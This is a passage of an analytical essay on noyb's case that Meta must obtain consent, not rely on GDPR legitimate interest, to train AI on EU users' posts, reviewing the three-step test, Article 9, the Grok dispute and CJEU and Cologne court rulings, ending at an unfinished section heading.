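# noyb's argument against legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training

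## What is noyb's claim, and which rules does it rest on?

noyb is a privacy group in Vienna that brings cases under European data protection law. Its dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is about the data on which Meta trains its AI models. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, and on the questions people put to its chatbot. People who do not want this can fill in an objection form. noyb's position is that Meta has to ask first, and may use only the data of people who say yes.

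Meta and noyb both base their arguments on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Meta relies on a clause that lets an organisation process personal data for a "legitimate interest" without anyone's permission. noyb says the clause does not cover training AI on social media posts.

### How noyb can bring a case

The group's full name is noyb – European Center for Digital Rights, and "noyb" stands for "none of your business". Its chair, Max Schrems, is an Austrian lawyer whose earlier complaints against Facebook led the EU's highest court to strike down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. In the Meta dispute, noyb acts on behalf of other people, as two pieces of EU law allow.

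Article 80 of the GDPR allows a person to mandate a non-profit body to complain to a regulator on their behalf. noyb filed its *Complaint* (2024) with the Irish regulator in this way, for a Facebook and Instagram user. Such a complaint costs the user little, but the regulator controls its pace.

The Representative Actions Directive, an EU law on collective lawsuits, lets approved "qualified entities" go directly to court to seek an injunction against an unlawful practice or compensation for a large group of consumers. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Privacy Rights Group NOYB Now Qualified To Bring Collective Redress Actions* (2024), compared these suits to American class actions, except that only approved non-profit organisations may bring them. The Irish government's *Register of Qualified Entities (QEs) in Ireland* lists noyb from 11 October 2024, and noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025)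 says it is also approved in Austria. According to *What to expect*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, noyb's actions can cover infringements from 25 June 2023 onwards, which is early enough to include the training that Meta announced in 2025. noyb threatened Meta with such an action in a letter of May 2025.

### Consent and legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, processing personal data is unlawful unless the organisation has a reason that the statute recognises. "Personal data" means any information about an identifiable person, and "processing" covers almost anything one can do with it, including storing and using it. Article 6(1) lists six legal bases:

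- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- the legitimate interests of the organisation or of a third party

Four of the GDPR's six legal bases are of little use to a company that wants to train a general-purpose model on old posts, so the argument is about whether the company needs consent or can rely on legitimate interest. A company that relies on the wrong basis can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

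The six legal bases have no ranking, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, repeated in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). noyb therefore has to show that legitimate interest fails for this kind of training, which would leave consent as the only remaining basis. It cannot win just by showing that asking people would be fairer or more polite.

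| | Consent (opt-in) | Legitimate interest (opt-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The company asks, and the person says yes before processing starts | The company assesses its own case and informs people; anyone who minds has to object |
| What silence means | No | The company may go ahead |
| What a later no does | The person may withdraw at any time without giving reasons, and the company must stop; what it did before stays lawful | The person may object at any time, for reasons to do with their own situation; the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override theirs |

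The largest practical difference between opt-in and opt-out is probably how they treat people who do not respond. If someone stopped using Facebook in 2012, never deleted the account and does not open Meta's emails, their public posts go into the training data under opt-out but not under opt-in.

Removing one person's data from a trained model is hard, so a late refusal is a problem whether the legal basis is legitimate interest or consent. Meta promised in its 2025 announcement that people could object at any time, but in the 2024 objection form that noyb quoted in its complaint, Meta told users that a successful objection would apply "going forward". noyb takes this to mean that the right to object is of little use once training has begun. That may be so, but consent would not remove the difficulty, because if someone agrees and withdraws after training, the model has already learned from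 their posts.

Legitimate interest allows data processing without consent, including where asking for it would defeat the purpose. In a May 2025 statement, noyb gave the example of a bank that films a thief. The thief will never consent to the camera, but the bank may still have a legitimate interest in running it. Facebook users are in a different position because Meta can contact them to ask for consent and already sends them notifications.

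noyb picked an example that suits its case, though. The GDPR does not reserve legitimate interest for situations where asking is impossible. Recital 47 (the recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) also mentions ordinary relationships between a business and its clients, and accepts that direct marketing may count. A marketer could perfectly well ask first.

### The three-step test

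Article 6(1)(f), the clause on legitimate interest, sets three conditions. The company must meet all of them and, under Article 5(2), be able to prove that it does.

A company relying on legitimate interest must first name the interest. The EDPB considers an interest legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present, not speculative. A bank's interest in preventing robbery qualifies. The test is fairly easy to meet for AI as well, since the EDPB's examples of interests that may qualify include developing a chatbot to assist users. noyb's complaint nonetheless argued that Meta failed this test because it named a technology rather than the aim the law requires.

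The next condition is necessity. The processing has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to serve it just as effectively. A camera over the counter probably meets this condition, but one in the staff changing room does not. For AI, the EDPB considers using personal data unnecessary if the company could reach its goal with a model that involves none. The amount of data also matters, so a company that wants everyone's posts from the past two decades has more to justify than one that wants a sample.

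The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and fundamental rights of the people in the data. If those people's interests or rights outweigh the company's interest, it may not rely on legitimate interest. There is no formula for this. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, how those people relate to the company and what might happen to them. For example, a bank customer who walks past a visible camera is little affected and not surprised to be filmed.

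Under Recital 47, this step includes assessing whether people could reasonably expect the use "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data. If they could not, their interests "could in particular override" those of the company. The word "could" means that an unexpected use is not automatically unlawful. But because expectations are judged at the time of collection, an email from Meta in 2025 cannot change what a user expected when posting in 2009. The EDPB treats the steps a company takes to inform people as relevant, but adds that meeting the GDPR's transparency duties is not enough by itself to make a use expected.

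### The provisions around the test

noyb also relies on several provisions that apply alongside the test.

Article 21 gives people the right to object. A company may ask for reasons and may refuse if it has compelling grounds. Meta promised to honour every objection form, which is more than the article requires. Under Article 17(1)(c), a person whose objection succeeds can also demand that the company erase the data, which is difficult once a model has been trained on it.

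Article 9 bans processing special category data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions cover explicit consent and data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public", but not legitimate interest.

Article 5(1)(b) sets out the principle of purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data and any safeguards.

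### Who decides

Meta runs its European business through a company in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) its lead regulator. The DPC can investigate, impose fines and order a company to stop processing or erase data. According to the EDPB, a regulator may order the deletion of an AI model if that is proportionate.

In its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the regulator said it raised concerns about Meta's plans in 2024, after which Meta paused them. The DPC made further recommendations before the training was due to start on 27 May 2025, and Meta responded with a simpler objection form, longer notice, and filters on the training data. The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards work. It did not decide in the statement whether the training is lawful.

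The EDPB's job is to keep the national regulators consistent. It can issue binding decisions when they disagree about a case, but Opinion 28/2024 is general guidance that the DPC requested, and it gives no verdict on Meta.

People can go to a national court instead of waiting for a slow regulator. They can sue the regulator if three months pass without news of their complaint (Article 78), or sue the company directly, including in the country where they live (Article 79). A German or Dutch judge may therefore rule on Meta's training while the DPC is still monitoring it, and two judges may well disagree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can resolve such a disagreement if a national court refers a question to it. The CJEU interprets the GDPR, its interpretation binds every court in the Union, and the national court then applies it to the facts. noyb relies heavily on CJEU judgments,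 the most important of which concerned Meta's advertising.

### A comment from 2009

Suppose that in 2009 Lena commented on a public Facebook photo that her friend Marek, whom she identified by his full name, could not come to the party because his multiple sclerosis had got worse. Marek has never had a Facebook account. In 2025 Meta wants to train AI on the comment.

The GDPR applies to the training even though the comment is older than the law, because the training is new processing. The comment is personal data about both Lena, who wrote it, and Marek, whom it describes. The GDPR may not apply to Lena herself, because Recital 18 exempts purely personal activity, including social networking, but that exemption does not cover the company that provides the network.

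With opt-in, Lena's consent would cover what the comment reveals about her but not what it reveals about Marek, because consent in the GDPR is a person's agreement to the use of data about themselves. Only Marek can consent to the use of his data, and Meta has no account through which to ask him.

With legitimate interest, Marek would have a right to object, but he would probably never learn that he had reason to, because Meta's notices go to people who use its platforms. Meta acknowledges that it handles data about outsiders. In an explanation that noyb quoted in the complaint, it gives the example of a person who appears in a photo that a user shares. If Lena happens to object, her comment should be excluded from training, and Marek would benefit by luck. In the balancing step, his expectations weigh against Meta because he had no relationship with Facebook and did not post the information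 there.

Purpose limitation supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Lena wrote to tell her friends why Marek was absent. That purpose has no obvious link to building a language model sixteen years later, and the subject is his health. Meta could respond by citing its safeguards, which the Data Protection Commission listed as including de-identification. If a filter removed Marek's name and nobody could then work out who he was, the rest of the sentence would no longer be personal data about him.

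Article 9 is the hardest rule for Meta to satisfy. Information about a disease is health data whatever its source, so Meta needs one of the ten exceptions. It does not have Marek's explicit consent. The exception for data "manifestly made public" covers only what the data subject made public, and Lena published this. On the plain text, then, Meta may not use the sentence while Marek is identifiable in it, however strong its legitimate interest. The plain text leaves open whether Article 9 applies to a stray remark in a bulk dataset that nobody assembled for its health details.

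The comment is also a problem for noyb's remedy. Asking users for consent, which noyb calls a "simple solution", would be simple for Lena, but if she agreed, Marek's illness could still end up in the training data without his permission. Meta would have to filter out such comments or find another lawful ground for using them, whether the system was opt-in or opt-out.

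## How did noyb build its case against Meta and other companies?

noyb first made its argument in June 2024, against a plan that it understood to cover almost everything Meta held on its users. Meta described the plan more narrowly in 2025. By then noyb was putting less weight on what Meta wanted the data for and more on what people lose once a model has learned from it.

### The complaints of June 2024

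Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June 2024. On 6 June, noyb (2024) announced complaints in eleven countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. Filing in several countries gave it a chance of a quick result, because Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national regulator impose an urgent halt of up to three months without waiting for the DPC, and the EDPB can then decide for the whole EU. noyb had little faith in the ordinary procedure because its cases before the DPC had so far taken more than sixteen months on average.

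noyb and Meta disagreed about which data was at stake. Meta's account came from one of its privacy policy directors, Stefano Fratta (2024), in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. He wrote that the company would train on posts, comments, photos and captions that adults had made public. noyb went by the privacy policy, which had no such limit and excluded only private messages between individuals. On that reading, Meta could use private photos, dormant accounts and records of visits to other websites, going back to 2007. noyb knew of the narrower description and quoted a version of it in the complaint, but considered only the policy binding. That is a reasonable way to read a legal notice. It also means that some of the complaint's strongest passages concern data Meta said it would not use.

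The policy described Meta's interest as "to develop and improve artificial intelligence technology". In the complaint, noyb (2024) argued that this is a means and not a purpose, just as an airplane is a way to get to Paris and not the aim of the trip. noyb listed what the wording would allow, including photo filters, credit ranking for outside companies, tools for influencing elections, military drones and a machine that makes as many paper clips as possible. The list is partly a joke, but the objection is serious because a regulator that doesn't know the aim cannot judge whether the data is necessary for it.

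But a company can fix this problem with better drafting. Four days after the complaint, Fratta said the aim was to build AI features that understand Europe's languages, geography and cultural references, an aim that a regulator could test.

noyb also argued that the legitimate interests mentioned in the GDPR's recitals are mostly defensive, such as preventing fraud or securing a network, and that making money is not enough. These arguments look weaker, since the direct marketing that Recital 47 allows for is neither defensive nor done for any reason but money.

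On necessity, noyb argued that no plausible purpose requires all the data of all European users since they signed up, with no age limit and no attempt to strip out names. It pointed out that other companies had built AI without such data. Fratta drew the opposite conclusion from other companies, writing that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data and Meta was following their example. Both claims can be true, because a company can train on Europeans' data without having Facebook's archive. The necessity test depends on how much worse Meta's models would be with less data. Fratta wrote that without public posts the models would not accurately understand regional languages and cultures, and noyb thought they would be adequate without them, but neither offered a measurement.

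noyb put most of its material into the balancing step:

- **Unlawful collection.** Before May 2018, Meta relied on consent that it inferred from people's use of the site. noyb considers that consent invalid, and says Meta then had no proper legal basis for much of its data until at least November 2023. If Meta should never have had the data, noyb argued, it cannot have an overriding interest in reusing it.
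- **Scale.** Meta's data on one person can fill thousands of pages. noyb compared this with ordinary uses of legitimate interest, such as keeping security footage of one place for a short time.
- **Non-public data.** Much of what people do on Facebook, including private posts and likes, is invisible to the general public.
- **Irreversibility.** Meta would apply an objection only to future training. noyb said this reduces the right to erasure to a right "to not have even more data processed".
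- **Market power.** Meta has about 400 million users in Europe, and leaving is hard when everyone else stays.

noyb added that people who joined to chat with friends or look at cat pictures could not have expected any of this. The point about non-public data falls away if Meta keeps to public posts. The point about unlawful collection does not, and no improvement to the objection form would answer it.

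Much of the complaint concerned Meta's opt-out form, because an opt-out protects people only if they can use it. noyb found that a user who clicked the link in Meta's email had to log in, landed on the newsfeed, and had to go back to the email and click again. The form then asked for the user's country, email address and reasons. When noyb entered "no reasons given", Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds, which suggests that nobody was reading the reasons. Fratta said the form was three clicks away and simpler than those of Meta's competitors. Fratta also said Meta had sent more than two billion notifications and emails about the plan.

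### Meta's pause

Meta paused the plan on 14 June 2024, eight days after noyb filed. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed the decision and attributed it to "intensive engagement" with Meta. According to an update to Fratta's post, the DPC had asked for the delay on behalf of the other European regulators.

noyb (2024) announced a "preliminary" win and thought the complaints had increased the pressure on the DPC, while admitting that nobody had explained the change of mind. The complaints probably helped. But Norway's regulator had called the legality of the plan doubtful two days before noyb filed, so at least one authority had reached its doubts independently. No regulator ruled on the three-step test.

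Meta said the pause prevented it from launching its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". noyb replied that Meta could launch as soon as it asked people for consent. Meta launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025, before it began training on Europeans' posts. The launch evidently did not depend on those posts, although they may still improve the assistant.

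### X and Grok

noyb used the same argument against X, formerly Twitter, which had started training the chatbot Grok on European users' posts in May 2024. Euronews (2024) reported complaints in nine countries that August, on a practice affecting more than 60 million people. X had switched the training on by default and had not told its users. noyb also had a new argument about necessity, which was that X could limit training to the data of people who wanted to use Grok.

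The DPC had already asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X on 8 August 2024, under a power it had never used before. X agreed to suspend the processing, and on 4 September it made that commitment permanent, so the court struck out the case. According to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024), X's lawyer said the company had deleted the European data collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. X denied any breach of the GDPR.

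X's users got a better result from this than Meta's users got from the pause, because X made a binding promise and deleted data. In The Journal's account, however, the promise concerned the data and not any model already trained on it. The case also produced no ruling on legitimate interest.

Schrems thought the DPC had deliberately avoided that question. In Neowin's *noyb hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices*, he said the regulator had acted "around the edges" by concentrating on safeguards and X's lack of cooperation. He based this on the oral hearing because the court papers were not public. His criticism may be too strong, since The Journal reported that the DPC did accuse X of breaching the GDPR in the way it trained Grok. But that accusation is different from a claim that X needed consent to train Grok at all.

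When the case ended, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024. In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into X that covers whether training Grok on public posts is lawful.

### The letter of May 2025

Meta's April 2025 plan was narrower than the one noyb had attacked, but not much narrower than the one Meta had described in 2024, which was already limited to adults' public content. The new plan also included people's conversations with Meta's AI, which Fratta had mentioned only as something the company might use in the future.

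noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025, thirteen days before training was due to start. Reuters' *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) reported that noyb would seek an injunction if Meta went ahead. The letter made eleven points, and the main ones concern lost rights, people who had no say, and the use of "public" posts.

noyb argued that people lose rights over their data because of how AI models work. It objected that Meta fully honours an opt-out only if it arrives before training, whereas Article 21 sets no such deadline. It also doubted that Meta could delete or correct someone's data inside a model, or tell them what data about them it contains. In noyb's view, Meta worsens the problem by publishing its Llama models for anyone to download, since it can hardly recall the copies.

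The Hamburg Data Protection Authority agreed about the technical problem, telling users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that nobody can currently remove the influence of training data from a model.

noyb also argued that an opt-out poorly protects special category data and people without an account. The earlier example of Marek's illness involved both.

noyb also disputed that Meta may use a post just because it is "public". By the Hamburg authority's definition, a post is public if the user's settings do not restrict who can see it. That includes posts by people who deliberately addressed the world and by people who never looked at the settings. It is hard to say that people in the second situation expected strangers to read their posts, let alone a company to train AI on them.

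The letter also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without consent. A training set that mixes Facebook and Instagram posts arguably does this. This argument helps noyb because Meta cannot use legitimate interest as a defence against it.

When noyb announced the letter, it did not repeat the complaint about "undefined" technology that it had made throughout the 2024 filing. This probably made the case stronger, because Meta can quickly rewrite a vague purpose but cannot remove a person's data from a trained model.

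Meta rejected the demand. In Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data for AI* (2025), the company described its plans as "fully compliant with EU data protection rules". It also said it had engaged with regulators. noyb argued that regulators had given no "green light" and had largely stayed silent about whether training without consent is legal.

noyb does not appear to have sued since. A German consumer group did, and lost an urgent application in Cologne later that month. In August 2025, noyb was still "assessing a potential class action".

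noyb said that damages of €500 for each of roughly 400 million European users would come to €200 billion. By August it was using a figure of at least 274 million users in the EU, which reduced the total to €137 billion. Both totals assume that every user is entitled to compensation and gets it, so they are better read as an upper limit at that rate than as a forecast. An injunction might hurt Meta more. noyb says an injunction would force Meta to delete any illegally trained model, even one that mixed European data with data from elsewhere.

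### Would enough people say yes?

noyb's alternative is for Meta to ask its users and train on the data of those who agree. It said that if 10% agreed, which would be about 40 million people on its own count, this would "clearly be sufficient" for learning European languages. It gave no evidence for the threshold.

Three months later, noyb (2025) published a survey it had commissioned from the Gallup Institute. The institute asked 1,000 Meta users in Germany whether they had heard of the training, remembered Meta's notices, and wanted Meta to use their data.

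| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Had heard of Meta's plans | 73% |
| Remembered the in-app notice (Instagram users) | 40% |
| Remembered the email (Facebook users) | 39% |
| Wanted Meta to use their data for AI training | 7% |
| Men who wanted this | 10% |
| Women who wanted this | 4% |

The 7% is below noyb's own threshold, and sampling error in a random sample of this size would be only about 1.6 percentage points either way. noyb did not address the gap. It could reply that more people might agree if Meta offered them good terms, and it had suggested in May that a promise of anonymisation would help. It could also reply that 7% is enough, because 7% of 274 million users is about 19 million people, who have surely written enough German and French to be useful. This second reply is weaker for smaller languages. Malta has little more than half a million inhabitants, so 7% of its users would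 be fewer than 40,000 people. The volunteers would also be mostly men if the German results held elsewhere, which is a problem for a model meant to reflect a whole society.

noyb presented the survey mainly as evidence about reasonable expectations, and here it is less useful. Someone can expect a thing without wanting it, as most people do with advertising. Nor does hearing of Meta's plan by 2025 show what people expected when they posted. The survey is better evidence that Meta's notices failed to reach people, which matters because an opt-out depends on them.

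noyb's extrapolation to the whole EU is shakier still. It multiplied a German result by the number of EU users and concluded that 68.5 million people had never heard of the plan. On its own figure of 27%, the answer should be about 74 million, and there is no particular reason to think that Italians or Poles were as well informed as Germans.

noyb also argued that Meta does not need the data of people who refuse, because OpenAI and the French company Mistral have no access to social media data and still make better models. This is a good argument about necessity. It is a poor argument for the feasibility of consent, because developers of large language models generally train on text from the open web without asking the people in it.

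### What consent would leave unsolved

Asking users for consent raises the same problem as letting them opt out, because their posts can contain other people's data. A user who posts a holiday photo cannot consent for the friends in it. noyb raised this problem against Meta in 2024, when it argued that the company could not separate the data of people who object from the data of people who do not. An opt-in would require the same separation for many more people, since Meta would have to treat silence as refusal.

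Consent is even harder to obtain for data from outside Meta's platforms. In its 2024 explanation, Meta said it also trains on public web pages and licensed data, which may include a blogger's name and contact details. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *AI Training with personal data Insta Facebook* (2024) warned that people without Meta accounts could therefore be affected, and that Meta offered them only the chance to object after the fact. Meta cannot send these people a notification asking for consent. In June 2024, noyb had called training a specific AI system on public data "already problematic", but its proposal to ask users for consent does not cover non-users.

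noyb's best argument against the opt-out could also count against an opt-in, because people can withdraw their consent. Training that took place before the withdrawal stays lawful, so withdrawal causes no difficulty if the finished model contains no personal data. But noyb argues that people's data stays in the model and that they keep their rights over it. If so, Meta would go on processing a person's data every time it ran the model, even after she had withdrawn the consent that allowed it.

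noyb can fairly answer that the two situations are not equally bad. Someone who says yes after a clear warning has at least accepted that the training is hard to undo, and someone who missed an email has accepted nothing. This is a real advantage, but it is one of fairness to account holders, and it does not make the model any easier to correct.

Anonymisation might solve more of the problem than consent does. If Meta could reliably remove everything that identifies a person before training, the friends in the photo would benefit as well as the user. The case for asking anyone's consent would also be weaker, because much less intrusion would remain to weigh against Meta's interest.

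### Which arguments reach beyond Meta

Some of noyb's arguments depend on Meta's history or size, and others would apply to nearly anyone who trains a large model.

| Argument | Whom it affects |
|---|---|
| Meta collected much of the data unlawfully | Meta, because the argument rests on its own record |
| Meta dominates its market | Meta, and perhaps a few other very large platforms |
| The Digital Markets Act forbids combining the data | Meta and the other platforms to which that law applies |
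| The company could simply ask its users | Any platform with accounts, including X |
| The company names no real purpose | Any developer with a vague privacy policy |
| The company uses more data than it needs | Any developer, depending on the data and the model |
| People did not expect this use | Any developer that reuses what people wrote for other reasons |
| The data includes outsiders and sensitive details | Almost any developer that trains on large amounts of human writing |
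| People lose their rights after training | Any developer whose model retains personal data |
| The company cannot recall a published model | Any developer that releases its models for download |

The arguments specific to Meta are easier to win without affecting the rest of the industry. For example, a court could hold that Meta may not combine Facebook and Instagram data without ruling on web scraping. The argument about lost rights is much broader. If a court accepted it as decisive, it would also be difficult for OpenAI and Mistral, which noyb cites to show that good AI does not need Facebook's data, to rely on legitimate interest.

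## Do court judgments support noyb's reading?

In its 2024 complaint, noyb told the DPC that the existing case law was "crystal clear", referring to *Bundeskartellamt*, the 2023 judgment in which the CJEU refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. That judgment supports noyb's argument about what users could expect, but it concerned a different use of mostly different data. A German court that considered AI training in May 2025 cited the same judgment and sided with Meta.

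### Advertising and product improvement

The case began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Meta collecting data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, linking it to their Facebook accounts and using it. A German court asked the CJEU which legal basis could cover this, and the Grand Chamber answered on 4 July 2023 (C-252/21).

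noyb relies mainly on two paragraphs. In paragraph 108, the CJEU explained necessity: a court has to check that the company could not reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. noyb takes this to mean that convenience for the company does not count, which is right. But the words "just as effectively" also protect the company, because Meta need not accept a gentler method that produces a worse model. Under paragraph 95, though, the burden of proof is on Meta.

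In paragraph 117, the Court held that a Facebook user "cannot reasonably expect" Meta to use their data for personalised advertising without consent, even though the service is free, and that the user's interests therefore override Meta's. noyb argues that people at least knew Facebook was in the advertising business, so if they could not expect personalised advertising, they can hardly have expected Meta to train AI on what they had posted since 2007.

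noyb's argument about expectations is hard to fault. But noyb misstated the judgment when it told the DPC that, according to the Court, personalised advertising is not a legitimate interest. In paragraph 115, the Court accepted that direct marketing may serve a legitimate interest. Meta lost at the balancing step, where the result depends on both how intrusive the processing is and whether people expected it.

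Training on public posts is less intrusive than advertising in some ways. In paragraph 118, the CJEU stressed that Meta was monitoring "a large part – if not almost all" of a user's online activities. Meta targets advertising by building a profile of one person and acting on it, whereas it trains models on posts that anyone could already read, without trying to find out anything about the people who wrote them.

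Training is worse than advertising in other ways. Meta can delete an advertising profile, but it cannot reliably remove a post from a trained model. A model that has memorised someone's phone number may also reveal it to a stranger. So the ruling on advertising does not automatically apply to AI training. It applies better to the 2024 plan, which noyb read as covering private posts and tracking data, than to the narrower 2025 plan.

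*The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (Truth on the Market, 2023), which is critical of the judgment, reads the Court's finding on users' expectations as being about data collected by other services. Paragraph 117 is not worded that narrowly. But the German court's questions were about data from outside Facebook, and in paragraph 151 the CJEU said users cannot expect Meta to process data "other than those relating to their conduct within the social network". A public Facebook post is conduct within the social network. noyb could reply that people expect Facebook to process a post to show it to others, not for any purpose Meta thinks of later.

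The closer analogy to AI training is probably "product improvement", which Meta also put forward as a legitimate interest. The Court said it could not rule out that improving a product is a legitimate interest, or that the processing may be necessary for it (paragraph 122). But it found it "doubtful" that this interest could outweigh those of users, given the scale of the processing, its impact and users' inability to expect it (paragraph 123). It left the final assessment to the German court. noyb can therefore cite a ruling on advertising, but only an expression of doubt on product improvement, which concerned data from outside Facebook.

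noyb has overstated the judgment from the start. On the day it came out, noyb's *European Court of Justice declares Meta's GDPR approach illegal* (2023) announced that the Court had "largely closed the doors" to using data beyond what the core service strictly needs, unless users consent. noyb wrote this from the live stream and the press release, before it had the full text. Paragraph 122 leaves the door open for product improvement, and paragraph 119 does the same for network security.

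The judgment is more helpful to noyb's proposed remedy. The CJEU held in paragraphs 147 to 150 that a company's dominance does not in itself make its users' consent invalid, provided that they can refuse a particular use of their data without giving up the whole service. Meta could therefore lawfully ask its users for consent to AI training, as noyb wants.

### Is making money a legitimate interest?

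noyb also cites *Google Spain* (C-131/12), a 2014 judgment under the law that preceded the GDPR, for the point that a commercial interest alone cannot justify indexing the web. A Spanish man had complained that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about his debts. The CJEU held that Google's economic interest was not enough on its own to justify such a serious interference with his rights.

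After *Google Spain*, Google could keep indexing web pages without asking anyone for permission. It had to remove results for a person's name if that person asked and had the stronger claim. This is much closer to an opt-out than to the opt-in noyb wants. But the opt-out works at any time, because a search engine can drop a link years after indexing the page. Meta cannot do the equivalent with a trained model, so the judgment supports noyb's argument about lost rights better than its demand for consent.

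In October 2024, four months after noyb's first complaints, the CJEU returned to commercial interests in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22), or KNLTB. The Dutch tennis federation had sold its members' details to two sponsors. A sports retailer got names and addresses for a leaflet. A lottery company also got dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign. The Dutch data protection authority fined the federation €525,000, arguing that only an interest recognised in law can be legitimate.

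The Court rejected that argument. A commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is lawful (paragraph 49), and no statute has to provide for it. This refutes noyb's claim that making money is not a legitimate interest. To support that claim, noyb had linked to guidance from the same Dutch authority whose view the Court later rejected.

On necessity, though, KNLTB may be noyb's best authority. In paragraph 51, the CJEU pointed out that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. According to paragraph 53, this may be the least intrusive option while serving the federation's interest "in an equally efficient manner". noyb proposes that Meta ask its users first in the same way. If Meta could train an equally good model on volunteers' posts, Meta would fail the necessity condition and a court would not reach the balancing step.

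It is unclear whether asking for consent would be equally efficient for AI training. In KNLTB, if half the members refused, the sponsor could still send its leaflet to the other half, and each of those addresses would be as useful as before. A language model depends on the amount and variety of its training text, so refusals could make the whole model worse. noyb asserts that 10% of users would be enough. If that is right, KNLTB comes close to deciding the case; otherwise, asking is not equally efficient and the passage gives noyb little support.

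There are two further reasons for caution. First, a three-judge chamber decided KNLTB without an Advocate General's opinion and left the question of equal efficiency to the Dutch court. Second, if being able to ask people first always made processing unnecessary, no business could use legitimate interest for data about customers it can reach. That would be hard to reconcile with Recital 47, which gives clients and direct marketing as examples.

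### Credit records and surveillance

noyb makes a smaller argument from *SCHUFA* (C-26/22 and C-64/22), a 2023 judgment about a German credit agency. The agency had copied information about people's release from their debts from a public insolvency register, and kept it after the register's own six-month period had ended. noyb takes the judgment to mean that any processing of public personal data must end as soon as someone deletes the published version, which is not possible once a model has learned from it.

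This is a broad reading of *SCHUFA*, a case about credit records. The credit agency held a retrievable entry about a named debtor that lenders could use against that person, while a language model normally contains no such entry. *SCHUFA* does support the narrower point that data keeps its protection when someone makes it public. But it also weakens noyb's argument about what counts as a legitimate interest, because the CJEU cited it in *KNLTB* as authority that "a wide range of interests" can be legitimate.

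The complaint also cites the Court's judgments on surveillance, including *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12), *Tele2* (C-203/15 and C-698/15) and *Schrems II* (C-311/18). noyb argues that if storing everyone's phone and location records to fight crime is disproportionate, using far more data to improve a chatbot cannot be proportionate. The comparison shows how trivial the purpose is. But those cases were about state access to confidential information, such as whom people call and where they are, whereas public posts are not confidential and Meta has no power to arrest people.

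### Cologne: what the court decided

On 12 May 2025, two days before noyb sent its letter to Meta, the German consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, after one day of oral argument (15 UKl 2/25).

These were interim proceedings, so the judges made only a summary assessment, and Meta had to show only that its facts were slightly more likely than not to be true. The judges said that in such proceedings they could not refer a question to the CJEU or ask the European Commission for its opinion. The consumer group had limited its application to public content, so the judges did not decide whether Meta could train on people's conversations with its chatbot.

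The court cited KNLTB and found Meta's interest specific enough. Meta had described an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday or draft a text. noyb's 2024 objection that Meta had named only a technology would probably have failed against this description.

On necessity, Verbraucherzentrale NRW argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only the data from people's interactions with its AI, and that it had to justify every data point. The judges replied that the law must not set conditions nobody can meet, and they saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. They added that scraping the web would be less suited to regional data and more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards would not apply. This reasoning is sensible for a decision made in eleven days, but it rests on what Meta had made plausible, not on any test of how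 much the posts improve the model.

In the balancing step, the court gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through search engines. It therefore thought training would not usually cause people new social or professional harm. Users could also make their posts private or object, and the court considered about six weeks enough time to decide. noyb's survey casts some doubt on this reasoning about users' choices, since most respondents did not remember Meta's notices.

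The judges accepted that a model may memorise personal data, that Meta can delete data from it only to a limited extent, and that people mentioned in someone else's post depend on that person to object. They noted that nobody can object for the accounts of schools and kindergartens, which may contain photos of children. But they declined to count later harms such as disinformation, which they thought were too hard to foresee and could be addressed through separate legal action.

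The court's most interesting finding for noyb is that users could expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. The court could not find that they expected it for older posts. Citing *Bundeskartellamt*, it also refused to consider the industry's habit of scraping the web when deciding what people may legitimately expect. The court therefore agreed with noyb's premise for about seventeen years of posts, but still ruled for Meta.

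That is a possible reading of the law, because Recital 47 says only that unexpected processing "could" tip the balance. It is harder to reconcile with paragraph 117 of *Bundeskartellamt*, where the CJEU went directly from finding that users could not expect the processing to ruling against Meta. A court that gave expectations more weight might have let Meta use newer posts but not older ones.

### Cologne: the weak points

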